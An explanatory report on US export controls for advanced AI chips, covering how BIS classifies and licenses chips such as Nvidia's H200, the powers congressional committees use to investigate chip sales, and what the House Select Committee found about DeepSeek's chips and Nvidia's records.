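# Congressional Oversight of AI Chip Exports and the Case for Frequently Updated Export Controls

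## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and who decides

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, usually a requirement to get a license first. Since October 2022 the United States has applied increasingly broad controls to advanced AI chips, mainly to keep China from getting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules, handles license applications and enforces the controls. Congress granted the power to do this by statute, and its committees question officials and companies about how that power works in practice.

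The chips are data center processors, and their best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which thousands of chips carry out in parallel. Running the finished model also takes chips, so a country short of them can train fewer large models and run fewer copies.

BIS sets out the security case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it published in November. Advanced models, in its account, could help a rival state develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, spy and sabotage through computer networks, and spread disinformation. (The rule has "Super Intelligence" where older rules have "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

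Supporters of sales answer that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American technology, and that a ban sends their money to Chinese chipmakers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes one such defense, that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

### The statute and the regulations

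The power to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, lists the provisions BIS relies on. Section 1753 covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 allows BIS to keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. Section 1762 exempts BIS from the usual federal requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect.

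That last provision makes chip rules unusually quick to change. The January rule loosened the policy on some sales to China, and the November rule tightened controls elsewhere. Both took effect on the day they were published and neither needed a vote in Congress, though the November rule invited comments for the following 60 days.

The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They contain the list of controlled items, the destinations for which each item needs a license, restrictions on particular users and uses, and the license review policies, which state how favorably BIS judges applications. Each entry on the list has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

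### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, totaled across all its processing units. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers' datasheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip is working on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

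The H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's guide to the January rule. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

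The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the applicable area includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Density matters because a buyer can link many small chips into one powerful machine. If the rules limited only TPP, a designer could keep each chip just under the limit and sell more of them.

The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted the entry in February 2025. A chip that meets the thresholds in any one row is in the category.

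| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the first threshold, so its density does not affect its classification. For a slower chip, density can determine the category. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls in 3A090.a if its die is 300 square millimeters (a density of 6.7), in 3A090.b if its die is 500 square millimeters (a density of 4), and in neither category if its die is 800 square millimeters (a density of 2.5). Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those for gaming computers, fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

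BIS amended this part of the EAR again in November 2026. The rule's summary lists changes affecting destinations, data centers and chip factories, but none to these numbers.

### One sale, from classification to shipment

An American exporter that wants to sell H200s to a cloud computing company in Shanghai first classifies the chip. The H200's total processing performance of 15,832 puts it in 3A090.a. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, so the sale needs a license. The exporter must also check whether the buyer is on the Entity List of restricted foreign organizations or plans to put the chips to military use.

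The application's outcome depends heavily on BIS's review policy. Until January 2026, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. It now reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States and has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within these limits. AMD's competing MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's figures. Chips that exceed either limit still face the presumption of denial.

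To get the more favorable review, the exporter has to certify a good deal, including that:

- the sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network;
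- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The exporter also lists any remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are located in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An application that includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export again faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

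BIS then shares the application with other departments. Commerce issues the license, but under Executive Order 12981, from 1995, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. A department that still objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level panel, and finally to the president.

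Approvals come with conditions, which for the H200 include testing and the screening of remote users. Under the policy President Trump announced in December 2025, the government would also receive a 25% fee on H200 sales in exchange for allowing them, according to a summary on JD Supra.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the Shanghai company had requested the same chips for a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia, the January rule would have kept the presumption of denial.

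### Where a license is needed now

The Malaysian example depends on ownership because, for 3A090 chips, BIS considers where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered as well as where the chips are going. The headquarters requirement caused some confusion after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance of May 31, 2026, that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

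The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and changed which destinations require a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains that license requirements again cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include countries of concern for national security and missile technology as well as those under arms embargo. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments.

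The larger change concerns remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will give companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H200s exceed that threshold.

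The new requirement also covers chips already abroad if a data center later starts renting them out on that scale. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS will review these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centers to be key issues in the public comments.

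Companies that make or package chips must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, such as with a datasheet from an approved designer or a transistor count below a set limit. In the 2025 text, the usual limit was 30 billion transistors, scheduled to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The November rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a license.

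### Who wrote the November rule

BIS is formally responsible for all of this, but it attributed the November rule to others. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the National Security Council, the president's security staff in the White House, and the Treasury Department with both ordering the rule and writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

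The legal authority is the same whoever writes the rule. But if the bureau that issued the rule didn't write it, a congressional committee may learn little from the bureau about why the threshold is 12,000,000 or why five countries were chosen rather than six.

### Which committees have a claim

The rules of each chamber explicitly assign export controls to one committee, Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in the Senate. These two committees would normally receive any bill to amend ECRA, and they oversee BIS most directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's December 3, 2026 hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why officials had let Huang put profits ahead of national security, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO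 Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

The House Select Committee on China, also known as the Select Committee on the CCP (Chinese Communist Party), can investigate, publish findings and recommend laws. It cannot report a bill to the House floor, so its proposals have to pass through Foreign Affairs or another standing committee. It is still vocal on the subject. On the day BIS released the text of the remote-access rule, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a step against loopholes that China had used "for years."

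Other committees each deal with part of the issue. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees oversee the agencies that track smuggling networks and Chinese military use of AI, and can see classified material that Foreign Affairs and Banking may not. House Energy and Commerce has a broad mandate over interstate and foreign commerce, which includes data centers and technology companies. The tax committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, handle tariffs and federal revenue, which gives them an interest in the 25% fee on H200 sales. The appropriations committees set the BIS budget, which affects how many people can review license applications and check where chips end up. The Armed Services Committees have no general authority over civilian exports, but they manage the annual defense bill, through which ECRA became law in 2018.

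## How a committee investigates chip sales

When a committee wants to know why BIS approved a chip sale, its staff usually start by writing letters, meeting officials and requesting documents. They learn much of what they need this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) calls these informal, voluntary methods the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Subpoenas and threats of prosecution come later, if at all, but no rule fixes the order of the steps, and a committee can skip some or take several at once.

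### The power to investigate

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred the power to investigate from Congress's power to make laws, notably in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why the attorney general had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal, and it wanted testimony from the attorney general's brother. A lower court sided with the brother, finding that the Senate was in effect putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed. Congress could pass laws about how the Justice Department did its work, so the justices presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony to help it write such laws.

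The legislative purpose requirement is loose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court wrote that Congress can investigate how existing laws are working, whether new ones are needed, and whether departments are corrupt or wasteful. But Congress has no general power to expose people's private affairs, and it is not a law enforcement agency or a court. A committee can therefore ask how BIS handled an exporter's applications and whether ECRA needs amending, but it cannot try the exporter for smuggling. Questions about an executive's personal life are harder to justify, unless they bear on how chips reached a prohibited buyer or how officials treated the company.

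Courts seldom stop an inquiry for lack of a legislative purpose. They do not examine members' motives, and a committee need not announce what legislation it has in mind. Many letters state a purpose anyway, in case of a later dispute. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote to the Commerce and State departments and the White House on November 11, 2026, and tied their request to oversight of export controls and to possible legislation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

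Courts apply a stricter test when Congress subpoenas a president's personal records. *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House committees' demands for Trump's financial records from his banks and accountants. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how heavily the demand burdens the president. The Congressional Research Service sees no sign that the Court meant to change the rules for ordinary investigations of agencies, but finds it unclear whether the stricter test covers a president's official records. A subpoena for BIS license files would therefore probably face the more lenient test for agency investigations, while the stricter test might apply to a subpoena for the notes of Trump's calls with Jensen Huang that Warren and Coons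 asked the White House to keep.

A committee can compel evidence only on subjects that its chamber has assigned to it. In 1953 the Supreme Court threw out a witness's contempt conviction because the committee had authority to investigate only direct lobbying of Congress, and the witness had tried to influence the public instead. This is one reason a committee with a weaker claim to jurisdiction over export controls takes care to explain how chips fall within its remit.

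### Letters, briefings and documents

Early in an investigation, members of Congress often ask agencies to preserve records. Warren and Coons asked for records of licensing decisions, diversion investigations, intelligence assessments and officials' communications with Nvidia to be kept, and gave the agencies six days to confirm that they had told their staff to do so. Such a request produces no information by itself, but it makes it hard for anyone who later deletes a file to claim they didn't know it mattered. The next day, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax committees, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter citing two laws against destroying records, with maximum prison terms of five and 20 years (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

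In other letters, members of Congress ask for explanations. In July 2026, a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time and had failed to update the Entity List meaningfully. Lawyers check the replies carefully, so surprises are rare. The replies are still useful because they commit the agency to one account, which investigators can later compare with its documents.

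A briefing is a quicker way for a committee to get information. On November 18, House Energy and Commerce Chairman Brett Guthrie asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department to brief his committee within two weeks, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based computing company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In an hour, staff can learn how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a decision and who took part. But a briefing usually leaves no transcript, and the agency picks the speakers.

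Obtaining documents generally takes longest. The agency's lawyers find and redact them, and the committee and the agency negotiate over what is missing. Even a cooperative agency may deliver them in batches over several months. Committees accept the delay because an email from the week of a decision is usually better evidence than an official's memory of it. Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, gave Lutnick until December 1 to supply communications about Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

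### Questioning witnesses

In a transcribed interview, members or staff question a witness behind closed doors and keep a verbatim record. The witness normally comes voluntarily, though often facing a possible subpoena. Three House chairmen asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for a closed-door session on November 18, as EconoTimes' *House Panels Seek Nvidia CEO Briefing as Subpoena Prospect Emerges* (2026) reported. He sat for an interview on December 1. It lasted 12 hours and left lawmakers frustrated, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

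Two House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath the next day. That night Republicans published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The full transcript came out on December 7, with the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). For the five days in between, the committee's own account of the interview was limited to what the majority had selected.

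A deposition is more formal than a voluntary interview because the witness testifies under oath and the chair can compel attendance with a subpoena. House rules give the two parties equal time and let committee lawyers question the witness with no member present. They also bar an agency's lawyers from the room, which the executive branch considers unconstitutional when the questions touch on privileged matters. Almost every House standing committee can take depositions in the current Congress, and the Select Committee on the CCP adopts the same procedure in its *Rules of the Select Committee*. The Congressional Research Service does not list Senate Banking among the Senate committees with this power, so the committee depends more on hearings and voluntary interviews.

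Public hearings are less useful for gathering information. On the Select Committee, the chair normally announces a hearing a week ahead. Each member gets five minutes for questions, and a witness can use up much of that time with one long answer. The chair may allow up to an hour of extended questioning, split evenly between the parties, and members have a week to submit written follow-up questions. The minority can call at least one witness. Hearings work better for confronting a witness with evidence staff have already found, or for getting a public promise to hand over files.

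### Subpoenas and contempt

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents, and chamber and committee rules determine who can issue one. In the House, the vast majority of committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee. The Select Committee's rule gives the chair this power and doesn't mention consultation. In the Senate, only the chairs of Homeland Security and its investigations subcommittee can issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. Other chairs need that consent or, typically, a committee vote.

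A company that considers a subpoena improper generally cannot sue to block it. It has to refuse to comply, risk contempt, and raise its objections as a defense. If the committee subpoenas the company's records from someone else, such as its bank, the company can sue to block the subpoena before the records are handed over.

Criminal contempt is the better-known way to enforce a subpoena. The House or Senate sends the case to the Justice Department, and a witness who willfully refused to comply can face up to a year in prison. This punishes the witness but does not necessarily produce the documents. The department also insists that it can decline to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge a commerce secretary who withholds license files on the president's instructions.

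Congress can file a civil suit to have a judge order the witness to comply, and a witness who defies the order is in contempt of court. A suit can get the information, but slowly. The House sued in 2019 to make the former White House counsel Donald McGahn testify. A three-judge appeals panel ruled against the House twice, the full court took up the case both times, and the parties settled in May 2021, agreeing to a closed-door interview. A statute authorizes the Senate to bring its own suits, but not against executive officials who refuse on the grounds of a governmental privilege. Either chamber can also have a witness arrested and held, though neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

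Garvey (2021), an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, testified that Congress had used criminal contempt and civil suits infrequently. The threat of contempt can be enough to get documents. During a 1990s investigation of the White House travel office, the House got disputed documents on the day it was due to vote on contempt.

Lying to a committee, or destroying evidence, carries heavier penalties than staying away.

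| Conduct | Law | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully refusing to comply with a valid subpoena | 2 U.S.C. 192 | 1 year |
| Making false statements to a committee's investigation, sworn or unsworn | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | 5 years |
| Perjury | 18 U.S.C. 1621 | 5 years |
| Corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry | 18 U.S.C. 1505 | 5 years |
| Destroying records to impede a matter under a federal agency's jurisdiction | 18 U.S.C. 1519 | 20 years |

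Perjury is harder to prosecute than making false statements. For perjury, the false statement must be willful and material, and the witness must make it in front of a quorum, which is two members on most House committees and one on most Senate committees. The law on false statements doesn't require a quorum and appears to cover interviews with staff. A committee can refer any of these crimes to the Justice Department, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

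A witness can lawfully refuse to answer a question if the answer could help convict them. This Fifth Amendment right belongs to individuals, so Nvidia could not use it to withhold company records.

An inquiry often ends with a published report, which may recommend prosecutions or new laws. The Select Committee, for example, published its findings on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as a report. It adopts its reports by majority vote, and members who ask for time to add dissenting views get at least two business days.

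### License files and the minority party

License applications contain prices, customers and technical details that companies don't want competitors to see. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)) requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep applications, licenses, related decisions and investigation evidence confidential unless the secretary of commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. These records are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which journalists use to request government records.

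The subsection does not authorize BIS to withhold anything from Congress. The information "shall be made available" to a committee or subcommittee of appropriate jurisdiction if its chair or ranking minority member asks. The committee and its members may not disclose material that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

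ECRA gives a committee's ranking minority member the same right to information on export licenses as the chair. This matters because the minority party normally cannot issue subpoenas, and agencies can ignore most of its letters without legal consequences. Meeks, as the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs, can ask BIS for every application to sell H200s to China. The right is weaker for members of other committees, because ECRA does not say which ones have appropriate jurisdiction. ECRA also sets no deadline for answering a request and no penalty for ignoring one. The minority still needs the majority's help to issue a subpoena if BIS stalls, or to publish what it has learned.

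As the ranking Republican on House Foreign Affairs, Michael McCaul used this route to request data on licenses to supply Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Commerce delivered the data in May 2021, and the committee, under a Democratic majority, voted to release it that October. According to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, BIS had approved 113 of 169 Huawei applications in a little over five months. The Reuters story *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reported that the Huawei licenses were worth $61 billion and that another 188 for SMIC were worth nearly $42 billion.

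BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicize licensing and misrepresent its decisions, as Bloomberg (2021) reported. The objection has some merit. A license only permits a company to ship, and VnExpress, covering a later release of similar data, noted that licenses generally last four years and that companies leave many partly unused. The totals therefore overstate what Huawei and SMIC received. Companies also tend to apply when they expect approval, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how BIS would treat a riskier sale. Even so, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* puts denials at less than 1% for the two companies. Without the request, the public would have known that both were on the Entity List, but not how rarely BIS turned down their suppliers.

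Section 4821(c) of ECRA also requires the president to notify the two main committees, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and to explain its "intent and rationale." If BIS cannot explain a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, these committees can ask for the explanation the president was required to give them.

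### The 2025 reporting law

Members had to know what information to request, and had to request it each time. Congress made part of this process automatic with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which Trump signed on August 19, 2025. Commerce must now report every year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on applications to supply certain restricted companies. For each application, the report lists the applicant, the item, the buyer and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the submission date. It also includes the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify that a buyer is using the goods as promised. Everything except the aggregate statistics is confidential, and Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation.

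The first report was due in August 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) quotes a trade lawyer, Luciano Racco, who expected the law to make some exporters more cautious, since a company in the report could attract a congressional inquiry or suffer from a leak. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already request all of this information. BIS now has to send it without being asked.

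Despite its broad title, the law covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo and are also on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a similar list of companies with military ties. Its reports would not include a Shanghai cloud company that buys H200s and is on neither list, or a data center in Singapore or Malaysia, whoever owns it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts only 16 new licenses for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, so the list of approvals in the first report may be only a page or two long. A committee that wants to follow chip sales to China still has to request information itself.

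### Auditors and classified briefings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can also see license files. ECRA allows GAO staff to share confidential information with Congress but with nobody else outside GAO. GAO accepts requests from ranking members as well as chairs, which gives the minority another way to investigate. Its auditors can look for patterns across hundreds of applications, such as how often BIS checks on buyers after a sale. But an audit can easily take a year, and the rules may have changed several times by then.

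Some of the best evidence about smuggling comes from intelligence agencies, which share it in classified briefings. Warren and Coons asked for a briefing on the risks from the suspected Chinese intelligence operation around Nvidia. Members may learn things that no company would tell them, but they can't repeat them at a public hearing, so a committee can be convinced that a buyer is a front for the Chinese military and be unable to explain publicly why it wants the sale stopped. Investigators therefore often try to establish the same facts from corporate records and other public sources, or ask the agency for an unclassified summary.

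### How an inquiry goes wrong

Delay is the easiest way to weaken an inquiry. In 2022, the year after the Huawei release, McCaul complained that BIS owed his committee several sets of license data "as legally required," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony*. He pressed for the data before the head of BIS was due to testify, because without it members would have had to take the answers on trust. Warning signs include missed deadlines and large deliveries of documents that are mostly press releases and published rules.

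An agency may also offer a senior official in place of the employee who handled the file. POGO, a watchdog group that trains congressional staff, advises them to ask for the legal basis for this refusal. Or the agency may say that it cannot discuss a matter under criminal investigation, an objection relevant to chip sales because the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed. POGO advises staff to respond by citing *McGrain*, which allows Congress to investigate alongside a prosecution. Even when the law allows a committee to proceed, it may hold back to avoid damaging a criminal case.

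Witnesses who say they do not recall are hard to challenge. Falsely claiming to have forgotten is a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove that the witness remembered. Investigators do better if they have the documents first and can show a witness an email that he or she wrote. The deadline that Meeks and Kamlager-Dove gave Commerce for its records was the day of Huang's interview, so even if Commerce met it, the records came too late to help anyone prepare.

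Overlapping inquiries cause similar trouble. In November 2026, members of at least six committees wrote to Nvidia or the administration about much the same events. The same lawyers have to spend time on each letter, and a witness who has answered one committee has an excuse to put off the next. Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee avoided some of the duplication by questioning Huang and Teter together. Still, competition among committees makes it harder for a single friendly chair to block an investigation.

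Privilege claims can keep the most useful evidence from a committee. A general counsel such as Teter can argue that much of what he knows is confidential legal advice. On the Select Committee, the chair decides whether to accept a claim of attorney-client privilege, and members can overrule the chair. Executive privilege, which protects some communications within the executive branch, is harder to overcome because the likely remedies are a prosecution that the Justice Department won't bring or a lawsuit that could last for years.

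A long lawsuit may also outlast the committee. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027. The Select Committee lapses then too unless the House votes to renew it. The House did so in 2025 and also gave the committee a new investigative jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. When a chamber changes hands, the new chairs can drop an inquiry, and the old ones lose their subpoenas. Because a minority may gain control, it makes sense for it to send preservation requests that it cannot enforce. If its members become chairs, they can subpoena the records that they asked the agencies to keep.

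## What committees found about DeepSeek and Nvidia's China chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that the computing needed to train V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $5.6 million. American officials had hoped that export controls would make such models much harder to build in China. Over the following year, the House Select Committee on China investigated which chips DeepSeek had and whether Nvidia had helped it use them.

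### The April 2025 report

The House Select Committee on China published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16, 2025. The same day, Chairman Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia and gave it two weeks to answer. They asked about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and its contracts with restricted Chinese organizations, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

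The committee therefore published its findings on chips before it had the seller's records. Its footnotes on chips mostly cite news stories and one analyst firm, SemiAnalysis. On other subjects the committee had its own evidence, including Chinese corporate filings and a written statement from OpenAI about how DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models.

The committee wrote cautiously that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The table lists the SemiAnalysis estimates the committee quoted, with the date each chip came under US controls.

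| Chip | Estimated number | Restricted for China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

The committee accurately described the chips as "currently restricted", but that is weak evidence of smuggling. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls existed. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to comply with the rules at the time. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, are hard to explain without a license or smuggling. DeepSeek could have bought some of the other chips after they were restricted, but the committee gave no purchase dates.

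The estimates come from *DeepSeek Debates* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), who "believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. The committee added the A100s and wrote that DeepSeek "has at least 60,000" chips. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gave the number as "over 60,000" under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement."

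Much of the argument that chips were being smuggled to China concerned Singapore. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen since 2022 while Singapore's had risen, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia replied that it records revenue by billing address, often that of an American customer's subsidiary, and that the chips ship elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. The figures are consistent with either explanation, because they show that most of the chips billed to Singapore were not shipped there but don't show their destination.

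The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charges were for fraud, and the link to DeepSeek came from Singapore's media, according to Reuters in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

### Other evidence on DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's own papers report much smaller numbers. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cluster of 2,048 H800s and a total of 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

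Patel and colleagues noticed that the R1 paper gave no computing figures, and suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on a preliminary model and about 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of what V3 took.

These figures are compatible with the SemiAnalysis estimate. The V3 cluster would be about a fifth of DeepSeek's H800s, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on GPUs at more than $500 million. DeepSeek could therefore have had a large stock of chips and still told the truth about its cheap final training run.

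DeepSeek's access to H100s remains in dispute. In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of them, but would not say whether the company had succeeded in evading the controls. Three other sources said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival company's chief executive had alleged. Nvidia said its own review pointed to "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." Reuters could not verify how many H100s DeepSeek had. DeepSeek probably had some H100s it should not have had, but the public evidence does not support a particular figure, including the committee's 10,000.

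Researchers who track computing power have not filled this gap. Epoch AI, a research group, does not explicitly model smuggled chips in its estimate of Nvidia sales to China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates chip use by five American developers and no Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million H100s. DeepSeek's estimated 60,000 chips would be about 2% of that even if all of them were as fast as an H100.

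### Nvidia's records

Nvidia gave the committee internal documents. Moolenaar described them in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on January 28, 2026, the same month BIS eased its policy on H200 sales (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" on H800s. As evidence, he quoted an internal Nvidia report that training V3 took only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, less than American developers typically use for leading models.

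*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives an American figure for comparison, which Moolenaar did not. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better.

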